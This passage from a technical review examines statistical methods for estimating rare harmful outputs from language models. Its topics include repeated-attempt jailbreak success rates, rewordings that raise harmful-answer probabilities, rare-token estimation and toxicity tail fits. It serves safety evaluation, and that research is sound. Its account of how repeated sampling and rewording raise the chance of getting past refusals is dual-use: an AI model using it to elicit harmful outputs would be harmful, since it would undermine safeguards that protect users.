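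They chose the Beta distribution because it combines easily with counts of successes, and they make no claim about domains of attraction. They suggest adding a lump of probability at exactly 0 for requests that can never succeed, and note that a similar extension would cover requests that always succeed. With a lump at exactly 1, p would not belong to any of the three domains of attraction.

With 159 requests, a test near a success probability of 1 would often have had no data. For example, the fit with α = 0.54 and β = 16.16 implies that the most vulnerable of 159 requests has a success probability of about 0.2, and that only about one request in 330,000 exceeds 0.5. What this fit implies about probabilities above 0.5 therefore comes from the formula, not from data.

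### Why repeated success follows a power law

Earlier experiments had found that success over k attempts follows a power law, both when models solve mathematics problems and when attackers try to get past their safeguards. The negative logarithm of the average success rate falls roughly as k^(−b) for some positive b. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this is odd, because a single problem with success probability p stays unsolved after k attempts with probability (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially. Their data confirmed this for individual problems.

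The power law appears when one averages over problems with different p. Suppose the density of p near 0 is C · p^(b−1). For large k, a problem is likely to remain unsolved only if p is around 1/k or smaller, where (1−p)^k is close to e^(−kp). The share left unsolved is therefore about

∫ C · p^(b−1) · e^(−kp) dp = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

with the substitution t = kp. When few problems remain unsolved, the negative logarithm of the success rate is almost equal to this share, so it follows the same power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the success rate follows a power law with exponent b, the density near 0 must behave like p^(b−1). For a Beta distribution b equals α, which gives the formula that Feng and colleagues use.

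The result for Llama 3 8B is an exception that supports the explanation. Attackers' success against it rose faster than any power law, and every prompt in that experiment succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of nearly impossible prompts slowed the average down.

Schaeffer and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" to mean that many queries have p close to 0. They do not mean a Fréchet-type tail, which has no upper limit and is therefore impossible for a probability. The exponent b describes these low-p queries, which are the safest, so it does not describe the riskiest queries that determine the worst-query risk.

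The difference also affects how researchers allocate their samples. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit the same Beta-Binomial model but always sample next from the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. A problem with p = 0.75 usually succeeds on its first or second attempt, and the method then doesn't sample it again until every other problem has a success too. They argue that distinguishing p = 0.25 from p = 0.75 adds little or no information. This is right for predicting success over many attempts but wrong for worst-query risk, because a developer would want to know which of the two values the riskiest query has.

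### Is the ceiling at 1?

The standard Beta distribution puts the upper end of p at exactly 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it fit their data poorly and that in most of their cases the largest success probability was much smaller, such as 0.01 or 0.1. They got good fits with a related distribution, the Kumaraswamy, modified to have an adjustable maximum c. Its survival function is (1 − (p/c)^α)^β, which is proportional to (c−p)^β near c. The tail is still of Weibull type with ξ = −1/β, but it ends at c instead of 1.

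The ceiling c matters more for safety than the value of ξ. If c is 0.1, no query will have more than a one-in-ten chance of producing the behaviour, however many queries users send. If c is 1, the worst query's chance of producing it approaches certainty as users send more queries.

The evidence for a low ceiling is weak. The samples contained 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts, and the largest value in a sample that small can be far below the largest possible value. For example, the Beta fit with β = 16.16 has a ceiling of 1, but its expected maximum among 159 prompts is only about 0.2. Kazdan and colleagues criticise the earlier work for using a method that places the ceiling just above the largest observed rate. They derived a proper likelihood for a model with an adjustable ceiling and found that the ceiling did not improve predictions. However, they predicted success in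 up to 1,000 attempts, which depends on the density near 0 and would hardly change if the ceiling moved.

### A test that does depend on β

There is a forecast that uses the upper end of the distribution: the chance that all k attempts at a query succeed. Swapping success and failure in the earlier formula gives

E[p^k] ≈ (Γ(α+β) / Γ(α)) · k^(−β).

A query contributes to this average at large k only if p is within about 1/k of 1. So if the share of queries that succeed on all k attempts falls as k^(−β), that is direct evidence for a Beta-like density of p near 1.

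Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested forecasts of this quantity on 104 combinations of a model and a benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per problem. Using 10 attempts per problem, they predicted the chance of 60 successes in a row with a mean error of 4.9 percentage points. Using each problem's observed success rate instead gave an error of 12 points. They allowed mixtures of up to four Beta distributions, but their selection criterion chose a single one in 95% of the fits. (In a mixture, the component with the smallest β would dominate near 1 and set the tail index.)

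This is the best support in this line of work for a Beta shape near the upper end. However, all the problems came from mathematics and science benchmarks, where a good model solves many questions almost every time. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has few or no queries that elicit a harmful answer that reliably. An error of a few percentage points also leaves a lot of uncertainty about a one-in-a-million query. Feng and colleagues' 10,000 attempts per request would allow the same test on harmful answers, at least for the attacks that succeed most often.

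*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that even with unlimited queries, making n attempts at each one determines only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, where p is a query's success probability. Many distributions of p share those averages but can differ in other ways, including how they behave near 0 and 1.

They give an example of two populations that produce exactly the same distribution of success counts with 64 attempts per query. In the first, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution with α = β = 1. In the second, p takes only a finite number of values. The first has ξ = −1, while the second has a largest value below 1 and belongs to no domain of attraction. No number of queries with 64 attempts each could distinguish them, so a Beta fit gives the first answer only because it assumes that p follows a Beta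 distribution.

The ambiguity can be large in real data. Singh and Singh used public results with 10,000 attempts per problem and asked what could be learned from only 16 attempts per problem, given unlimited similar problems. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest possible failure rate after 1,000 attempts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. In one of the four, the Beta-Binomial forecast of the remaining failures was at least 85 times too low, under one convention for problems with few or no successes. These results concern success probabilities near 0, but the same mathematics applies near 1 with success and failure swapped.

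### Measuring the probabilities directly

With enough computing power, one can estimate each query's elicitation probability without assuming a distribution. Angell and colleagues did this for their 313 harmful queries on five open models, with 10,000 answers per query. They counted an answer as harmful if the judge scored it at least 0.75 out of 1. The table repeats the earlier result for Llama-3.1-8B and adds the other four models. Its columns give the share of queries that drew a harmful answer when the most likely token was always chosen, and the share that drew at least one in 10,000 random samples.

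| Model | Likeliest tokens only | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but clearly differ in the second. The second column mostly shows how many queries have a probability above roughly one in 10,000, and it doesn't show how high the probabilities of the riskiest queries are.

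To cover more queries, they used importance sampling, which reweights answers from a less safe version of the model, to estimate the probability of a harmful answer for 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 queries. For one query, Phi-4's estimate went from 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording to 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the most harmful rewording. For another, Qwen2.5-7B's went from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45. The 5 × 10⁻¹² estimate is too small to confirm by any feasible amount of plain sampling, but new samples supported the general pattern. For 100 of the queries, they drew 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to the original wording and 100 to the most harmful rewording. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61%.

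Shifts of this size mean that a list of distinct questions, each in one wording, can miss much of the upper tail.

### The forecast for unseen queries

Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings as an evaluation set to predict how likely the other 70%, which stood in for deployment, were to include a query above a given risk τ. They calculated this chance as 1 − F(τ)^n, where n is the number of deployment queries and F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a probability of at most τ. They mention the three limiting types of extreme value theory in an appendix but say that their analysis does not rely on them. Because they did not fit a tail, the good match between forecast and outcome is not evidence for any of the three types.

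A forecast made this way gives zero probability to any query riskier than the worst one in the evaluation set. With a 30/70 split between evaluation and deployment, the riskiest query lands in the deployment set 70% of the time, and the forecast then gives it zero probability. The error in risk can still be small because the two sets are similar in size and their maximum risks are often close, but they may not be if the deployment set is a thousand times larger.

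The random split also leaves almost no new questions in the deployment set. With 25 rewordings per question, the chance that all 25 land in that set is 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500. Keeping all the rewordings of a question on the same side would have made the test harder and more realistic.

### What sampling hides

Even 10,000 answers per query are too few to measure very small values of p. If none of them is harmful, the 95% upper limit on p is about 0.0003, and the true value could be 10⁻⁴, 10⁻¹² or zero. On Olmo-3-7B, 82% of the queries produced no harmful answers. With 100 answers per query, the number that Jones and colleagues used for most of their repeated-sampling test, the upper limit after no harmful answers is 0.03.

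Analysts have to assign a success probability to such queries, and the choice affects the results. In one of Singh and Singh's data sets, 87 of 140 programming problems had no successes in 10,000 attempts. Treating their success probability as zero gives an average failure rate of 71.3% after 1,000 attempts. Adding half a success to each count, a common correction, gives 67.8%.

Queries with a few successes are uncertain too. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001 with a 95% interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018. (Angell and colleagues give this interval in a footnote, but misprint the upper end as 0.00018.)

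The same problem occurs near 1, the region that determines the Beta model's tail index. A query that succeeds in all 100 attempts could have any p above about 0.97. The distance from 1 is what matters for β, and it is ten times larger at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.999. Yet a query with p = 0.99 still has a 37% chance of succeeding in all 100 attempts.

Sampling noise can also create the appearance of a tail where none exists. Suppose 1,000 queries all have p = 0.01 and a researcher samples 100 answers to each. The highest observed rate will almost certainly be 5% or more, five times the true maximum. The Beta-Binomial formula corrects for this if p has a Beta distribution. Otherwise, the remedy is to draw new samples for the queries that scored highest and estimate their probabilities from the new samples alone. A study of worst-query risk would therefore concentrate its sampling on the queries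 that succeed most often, which Kazdan and colleagues' method samples least.

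## The case for tails heavier than Gaussian: rare tokens and model activations

The exponential and bounded interpretations are based on elicitation probabilities. The evidence for heavier tails comes from the output logits and the activations that produce them, which the model computes before those probabilities. Researchers first fitted a Gaussian to differences between logits, but it predicted the frequency of rare outputs barely better than guessing the same number every time. Later researchers got better estimates by modeling the activations with a heavier-tailed distribution.

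Power-law tails are heavier than Gaussian, but so are exponential and lognormal tails, which are of Gumbel type. Evidence against a Gaussian therefore supports a power law only if it also rules out these alternatives.

### How often a rare token comes first

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a chosen target token gets the highest output logit when a model is given random inputs, a task they call low-probability estimation. The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness comes from the input.

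*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent catastrophic behaviour too rare to appear in testing. The paper explains why it wants a method that doesn't depend on finding examples. If a model output a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen hash, but anyone could estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. Similarly, researchers might be able to use a model of the activations to estimate the probability of a failure that no search can find.

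Wu and Hilton used three small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They built eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code, English words and Spanish words. Each input had 21 to 34 tokens, each drawn independently, so most inputs were nonsense.

To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then chose 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For hexadecimal inputs, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so they used them all. Each estimation method could run the model about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With that budget, plain sampling would usually find no input for which the model ranked the target token first.

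### Two ways to extrapolate

The first method uses the margin, the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The target comes first when the margin is above zero. (Wu and Hilton subtract the highest logit including the target's own, but the two definitions agree on almost every input for tokens this rare.) They estimate the margin's mean μ and standard deviation σ from the 65,536 inputs. If the margin is Gaussian, the probability that it exceeds zero depends only on z = |μ|/σ, the number of standard deviations between the mean and zero. This probability falls roughly as exp(−z²/2) far out in the tail.

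In practice they used the formula

exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

and chose a, b, c and ε to minimize the error across the target tokens for each input distribution. This gives the Gaussian considerable help, because the choice uses the true probabilities that the method is supposed to estimate.

The second method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, works with the activation vector that the model multiplies by its last matrix to get the logits. It has four steps:

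1. Record this vector for each of the 65,536 inputs.
2. Whiten the vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would put the target token first, and split every recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
4. Combine every part with every remainder, giving about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and count the share that put the target first.

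The gain comes from treating the part and the remainder as independent. If both contribute equally to a one-in-a-billion event, about 32,000 inputs are enough to detect it, because each only has to reach a value that occurs about once in 32,000 inputs. If the event depends on only one of them, recombining them doesn't help. The method assumes no particular tail shape for either and never uses a value more extreme than one it has recorded.

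For comparison, Wu and Hilton included the best constant guess and two versions of importance sampling, which searches for inputs that favour the target token and then corrects for the search. Some methods returned zero for many tokens, and the error measures don't work with zeros, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. The table converts their squared errors in log-probability into typical (root-mean-square) factors of error, averaged over the eight input distributions.

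| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Gaussian fit to the margin | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling (better version) | 4.4 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The Gaussian fit explained only about a tenth of the variation in log-probability between tokens. It improved on the constant by 3% to 5% on Wu and Hilton's main error measure, which penalizes underestimates more heavily. It did worse than the constant in two of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution.

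### Does the failed fit show a heavy tail?

If margins had heavy tails, an unadjusted Gaussian would underestimate the probabilities. This can't be confirmed from Wu and Hilton's scatter plots, because they show the Gaussian estimates only after an adjustment that removes any error shared by all tokens, including a general tendency to be too low or too high.

Even if an unadjusted estimate were clearly too low, the tail could still be exactly Gaussian, because a modest error in the estimated standard deviation produces a large error in the forecast. Suppose the mean margin is six estimated standard deviations below zero, which gives the target token a probability of about 1 × 10⁻⁹ under a Gaussian. The probability is 25 times higher if the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the estimate, and 75 times lower if it is 10% smaller.

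A likely problem is that the standard deviation describes typical inputs, while the tail depends on unusual ones. Suppose half the inputs have margins with a standard deviation of 0.9 and the other half 1.09. The overall standard deviation is almost exactly 1, but the wider half produces nearly all the extreme values. Random sampling error is too small to matter here, since with 65,536 inputs from a Gaussian, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by only about 0.3%.

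The table shows the probability of reaching zero from six estimated standard deviations away under five assumptions.

| True distribution of the margin | Type | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gumbel | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mixture of two Gaussians, as above | Gumbel | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Gaussian, 10% wider than estimated | Gumbel | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Laplace (exponential on both sides) | Gumbel | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
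| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | Fréchet | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

An underestimate by a factor of 10 or 25 would therefore be weak evidence about the tail's shape. A factor of 100,000 would rule out a slightly misjudged Gaussian, but it wouldn't distinguish an exponential tail from a power law, since the last two rows differ by less than a factor of three.

The number of standard deviations between the mean margin and zero would be more informative. For a token with a true probability of one in a billion, the mean should be about 6 standard deviations below zero if margins are Gaussian, 14 if they follow a Laplace distribution, and 77 if they follow a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom. Wu and Hilton's paper does not report these distances, but their code is public and the calculation takes little compute.

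The adjusted results suggest that the shape of the margin's distribution varies between tokens. If every token's margin had the same distribution apart from its mean and width, the true probability would depend only on z, and a curve with four adjustable constants should have fit it reasonably well, whether the shared tail was light or heavy. But z was a very weak predictor of which tokens were rarer.

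Tails could be heavier than Gaussian because some tokens have the highest logit only after a particular pattern. Wu and Hilton give the example of a logit that is high only when the last two input tokens match. If the pattern occurs in one input in a million, a sample of 65,536 will usually contain no examples, and the mean and standard deviation will hardly reflect it. The token's probability then depends on how often the pattern occurs, which can't be estimated by fitting a curve to ordinary inputs.

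Jones and colleagues' log-normal baseline usually underestimated worst-query risk, which is evidence that elicitation scores have a heavier tail than the baseline's fitted Gaussian. They treat the same tail as exponential.

### Why recombined activations overestimate

Recombining activations gave better results than the Gaussian fit but still produced errors. When Wu and Hilton used far more than 65,536 inputs, the estimates improved and then levelled off, still worse than importance sampling. They concluded that the errors came from the independence assumption, because errors from too few samples would have kept shrinking.

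In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu found that these errors are mostly overestimates and grow as the target token gets rarer. They first corrected a bug in the public code, which improved the method's results. They attribute the remaining overestimates to heavy-tailed activations dominated by outliers, since such activations can be uncorrelated without being independent.

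This explanation is incomplete, because heavy tails alone don't determine the direction of the error. For example, suppose two uncorrelated quantities each follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. If the same inputs tend to make both large, as in the standard two-dimensional Student-t, their sum exceeds a very high level about 5.7 times as often as each quantity does alone. If they are independent, it does so only twice as often. Assuming independence in the first case would therefore underestimate the probability by a factor of almost three.

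Overestimates, by contrast, require that the combinations that put the target first occur less often in real activations than independence implies. The final normalization could contribute, because it keeps each vector's length roughly fixed and so limits how large the remainder can be when the other part is large. Different kinds of input may also produce the extreme parts and the extreme remainders, so that recombining them creates vectors no real input would give. In either case, the true probability falls faster than the recombined one. The overestimates are therefore evidence that the pieces are dependent, and at best weak evidence that the logits have a heavy tail.

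### Climbing to a rare token in stages

Parulekar and Liu replaced recombination with multilevel splitting, which, like Eshra and colleagues' method for long responses, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. They used the same small models and input distributions, and the margin served as the measure of progress. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with 2,000 real activation vectors, whitened as before.
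2. Set a threshold that 40% of them exceed, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 vectors again.
4. Move each copy randomly in 900 small steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold.
5. Repeat with a higher threshold until the margin reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the surviving shares. A one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is roughly 10⁻⁹.

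The random moves in step 4 require a formula for how common each activation vector is. The formula's tail shape matters because the moves soon take the vectors beyond any recorded activation. Parulekar and Liu gave each whitened coordinate an independent Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.2. They chose it over a Gaussian by comparing errors on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, a range that ordinary sampling can measure.

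In matched comparisons, the Gaussian's loss was a median of 5.12 times as high. This ratio compares losses, not errors in the probabilities themselves. If the loss were squared error in log-probability, the Gaussian's errors would be about 2.3 times as large on the log scale.

On the rare tokens, the new method's estimates were centred closer to the truth than recombination's. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method's average loss was much lower for the 1-layer and 4-layer models and about the same for the 2-layer model. Recombination did better when the loss penalized underestimates more than overestimates, because the new method occasionally gave estimates that were far too low.

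### Is the gain from tail shape or width?

The Student-t differs from the Gaussian in width as well as tail shape. In Parulekar and Liu's published algorithm, the Student-t has a scale of 1, which gives it a variance of 5/3 and a standard deviation of 1.29, while the whitened activations and the standard Gaussian both have a standard deviation of 1. Making a Gaussian 29% wider, without changing its shape, raises the probability of exceeding six of the original standard deviations by a factor of about 1,700.

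The width may account for most of the gain on the tuning tokens. Suppose the margin is roughly a weighted sum of all 512 coordinates, with similar weights. If the coordinates are independent Student-t values, their sum is close to Gaussian except far out in the tail. By a rough calculation, the tail would follow a power law only at probabilities of about one in ten million or lower. The tuning tokens are at least a hundred times more common than that, so for them the Student-t model would behave almost exactly like a wider Gaussian. If a few coordinates dominate the margin, the heavy tail would matter at higher probabilities.

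Parulekar and Liu also varied the degrees of freedom, testing the 2-layer model on 12 target tokens for each of three input distributions. They counted how often the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low. The table gives their results for hexadecimal inputs. The standard deviations in it are correct only if they kept the scale at 1 throughout.

| Degrees of freedom | Tail index of each coordinate | Standard deviation | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
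|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.73 | 0 of 12 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.29 | 1 of 12 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.12 | 6 of 12 |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 0 | 1.00 | 11 of 12 |

This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a Gaussian's tails can be much too light. It also shows the direction of the error, at least for hexadecimal inputs, which Wu and Hilton's plots don't settle. But the distributions get wider as their tails get heavier, so the table can't separate the effect of width from the effect of tail weight. Repeating the test with every distribution rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 would separate them.

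The results for the other two input distributions, English words and Python code ending in a colon, are evidence against heavier tails. The number of very low estimates hardly changed with the degrees of freedom. If those margins had tails like a Laplace or Student-t distribution, a Gaussian model should have underestimated the probabilities of the rarest tokens by far more than a factor of 1,000. Hexadecimal inputs may therefore be an exception. The new method also had its worst results on them in the main experiments, where it did worse than recombination for the 2-layer and 4-layer models.

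In the remaining comparison, Parulekar and Liu tested dependence by replacing the independent coordinates with a joint Student-t, in which all coordinates tend to be extreme together. The number of very low estimates for hexadecimal inputs fell from one to zero. They take this as a sign that the independent model misses part of the joint tail, which is plausible, but the difference is a single token in a single run.

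The low estimates seem unlikely to result from the random moves exploring too little, because successive scores became nearly unrelated within a few dozen steps, far fewer than the 900 available. Across five repeated estimates per token, chance variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance in the errors. Most of the error was specific to the token, which again suggests that one distribution cannot describe the approach to every target.

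Noise in the ground-truth probabilities matters more for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 2³² inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of 48%. That is still small compared with errors of several orders of magnitude. Parulekar and Liu removed tokens that had appeared fewer than 50 times and found that their method kept its advantage when they gave more weight to rarer tokens, though not on every measure.

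### What the activation model leaves open

A successful Student-t model of activations would not by itself show that logits have power-law tails. Parulekar and Liu use activations from before the model's final normalization, which rescales every vector before the model computes its logits and can remove extremes in overall size. They also did not estimate a tail index from the activations. Their plots show that a few raw dimensions vary far more than the rest, but a dimension with very large variance can still be Gaussian. They acknowledge that whitening does not establish independence or a joint Student-t fit.

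The method can also reach activation vectors that no real input produces. Starting from real activations makes this less likely, but the random moves have to go beyond the recorded values to reach rarer events.

All of this evidence comes from models with at most four layers and random, mostly meaningless inputs. Parulekar and Liu leave open whether their Student-t model works for larger models. Wu and Hilton point out that single-token outputs are also easier to block than the longer harmful answers that concern developers. The Alignment Research Center says Wu and Hilton's two extrapolation methods could run on realistic prompts without modification, since neither requires knowing how the inputs were generated.

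More recently, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid modelling activations in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by applying a similar splitting idea to partly written responses. They continue promising responses more often, drop some of the others, and track the probability that each one represents. Internal activations only help decide which responses to sample more, so a poor choice makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Methods like this could provide tail measurements for testing the Gaussian and Student-t models, though they estimate the probability of rare responses to a fixed prompt, whereas Wu and Hilton vary the input.

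### Measured tails for whole completions

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and colleagues measured how often extreme completions occur, without assuming a tail shape. They studied TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They gave it the beginning of a story about a rhinoceros, generated 100-token completions, and recorded each completion's log-probability and a readability score based on word and sentence length. The prompt was fixed, so the scores varied only because the model sampled its tokens at random.

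The researchers generated about 4.2 million completions directly. To measure rarer scores, they repeatedly cut a completion at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and favoured rewrites with more extreme scores. They then corrected for this preference to estimate how often such scores occur under normal use, including frequencies orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could measure. Doubling the number of steps sometimes changed the far-tail estimates substantially, so they regard those estimates as reliable only to the right order of magnitude.

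Dorman and colleagues describe both distributions as "strongly non-Gaussian" and attribute this to correlations between tokens. If the log-probabilities of 100 tokens were independent and similar in size, their sum would be roughly Gaussian near its centre. But in real text, the choice of one token affects the next. This effect is strong in the least readable completions, where the model repeats a syllable such as "ru" for dozens of tokens. Once the repetition starts, each further repeat is likely, so a very long word can have a fairly high probability.

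This mechanism could easily produce a tail heavier than Gaussian. If each repeat has the same probability r of being followed by another, the probability of a run of at least k repeats is proportional to rᵏ, which is an exponential tail. A tail heavier than exponential would require repetition to become more likely as the run gets longer.

The sampling behaviour hints at this. Dorman and colleagues weighted completions with readability score x by a factor proportional to e^(λx), so a larger λ favours high scores more strongly. If the tail falls more slowly than e^(−λx), the most extreme values dominate the sample. At large λ, their samples often got stuck in highly repetitive text. But the procedure would also get stuck if ordinary rewrites rarely matched an extreme completion, whatever the shape of the tail.

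They did not fit a tail index to either score. They capped the readability score at 15, partly to stop rare extreme completions from trapping the sampler, so those data are poorly suited to such a fit. The log-probabilities are uncapped, and fitting their upper and lower tails would give a more direct answer than the Gaussian and Student-t comparisons, though only for one very small model and a handful of prompts.

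## The case that current data cannot fix the shape: toxicity and reward scores

The most direct way to find a tail type is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest scores and check the sign of its shape parameter ξ. Zhou did this for toxicity scores in June 2026 and got estimates from −1.01 to 1.21, the most credible of which use only about 300 scores per model. Measurements of reward scores, which developers use to train models and to choose between responses, are similarly limited.

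### Five checks before comparing tails

Zhou wanted to know whether ξ reveals differences between models that simpler statistics miss. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Before the runs of 30,000 prompts, Zhou fixed five checks that a pair of models must pass:

1. Mean: the 95% interval for the difference in mean score lies within ±0.10 on the log-odds scale.
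2. Worst tenth: the interval for the difference between the averages of the worst 10% of scores lies within ±0.20.
3. Sample size: each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. Fit: the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the observed exceedances with the fitted curve, does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution at the 5% level.
5. Stability: moving the threshold two percentage points either way, for example from the top 3% to the top 5% or the top 1%, changes ξ by less than 0.05 for both models.

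A pair that passed all five checks would count as having different tails only if the 95% intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10. No pair met all these conditions. Five of the six pairs differed too much in their mean or worst tenth, which left only the pair of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B to compare.

### How many scores an estimate needs

With k exceedances, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. The case ξ = 0 shows where this comes from. The logarithm of the generalized Pareto density is

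−log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) · log(1 + ξy/σ).

When σ = 1 and ξ = 0, the exceedances y follow the density e^(−y). At these values, the derivative of the log-density is y²/2 − y with respect to ξ and y − 1 with respect to σ. Both derivatives have mean zero, their variances are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1.

If σ were known, each exceedance would provide 2 units of information about ξ. Estimating σ from the same data removes the overlap between the two derivatives, which leaves 2 − 1²/1 = 1 unit. So k exceedances provide k units, giving a standard error of 1/√k. R. L. Smith's general result from 1987 multiplies this by 1 + ξ when ξ is above −1/2.

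For two models with k exceedances each and similar ξ, the standard error of the difference is (1 + ξ)√(2/k). A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ if Δ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With ξ near zero, this requires

k ≥ 2 · 2.80² / Δ² ≈ 15.7/Δ².

Detecting a difference of 0.10 therefore takes about 1,570 exceedances per model. That requires 31,400 prompts with the threshold at the top 5%, slightly more than Zhou used, or 157,000 with the threshold at the top 1%.

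Zhou's rule is stricter than this test. On exceedances simulated from known distributions, it detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time, however large the sample. With 1,500 exceedances, it detected a difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials.

### Three apparent findings

The first apparent finding came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts. Zhou added random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt inside Qwen2.5-3B to test whether this changed the tail of the toxicity scores. The estimate of ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with moderate noise, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

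The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, almost as large as the difference. Every pilot fit passed the Anderson–Darling test, which has little power with so few observations. Zhou says the sample-size check revealed this error, but the two intervals also overlapped widely, so the interval rule would have revealed it too.

Fitting raw probabilities caused a different error. At the top 5%, the shape estimates for the four models were 0.91, 0.98, 0.93 and 1.21. These imply power-law tails, which a score capped at 1 cannot have. At the top 1%, Mistral-Nemo's estimate was −1.01. Both results come from the scores bunching up near 0 and 1.

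At the top 5%, the Anderson–Darling test rejected three of the four fits but not the one for Qwen2.5-3B, which had ξ = 0.91, so passing the test does not make such an estimate believable. Scores with a maximum can still give plausible estimates. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) fits the same distribution to cosine similarities, which also cannot exceed 1, and gets ξ = −0.39.

Zhou then converted the scores to log-odds and compared all six pairs at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%. One comparison, between Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B at the top 3%, passed every check except the one for stability, with a difference in ξ of 0.139. Zhou rejected it as a chance result of the choice of threshold, saying that Qwen's ξ moved by more than 0.05 at both neighbouring thresholds. But the published estimates for Qwen are 0.008 at the top 3% and −0.004 at the top 1%, a change of only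 0.012, so the rejection must depend on the top 5% alone.

This is the least certain of the three false positives. With about 900 exceedances per model, a difference of 0.139 is roughly three standard errors, which is borderline after correcting for 30 comparisons. The two models also differed by 0.095 in the same direction at the top 1%. With 300 exceedances each, a difference would have to be about 0.23 for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Zhou accepts that the result shows only that no difference above 0.10 was detected in the one comparable pair.

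### Why the estimates move with the threshold

Zhou also plotted ξ on the log-odds scale for thresholds from the top 30% to the top 1.5%. Each model's estimates varied across thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19. Sampling error is too small to explain this spread, which Zhou treats as noise. The standard error is about 0.01 at the top 30% and about 0.05 at the top 1.5%.

Most of the movement must therefore be a real change in local shape as the threshold rises. More prompts would help only by allowing a higher threshold, where the local shape may have stopped changing.

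### The log-odds estimates

The main estimates use log-odds and a threshold at the top 1%.

| Model | Estimated ξ | 95% interval | Anderson–Darling p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.004 | −0.134 to 0.110 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.055 | −0.229 to 0.047 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.099 | −0.217 to −0.013 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo | −0.179 | −0.273 to −0.088 | 0.25 |

Zhou summarises these estimates as ξ ≈ 0, a Gumbel-type tail, but two of the four intervals exclude zero. Llama-3.1-8B's result is marginal. If the true ξ were zero, a negative estimate would have to be below about −0.11 to be significant. Mistral-Nemo's estimate is about three standard errors below zero and remains significant after correcting for testing four models. Taken literally, it implies a bounded tail, but unbounded Gaussian scores would also give slightly negative estimates at this threshold.

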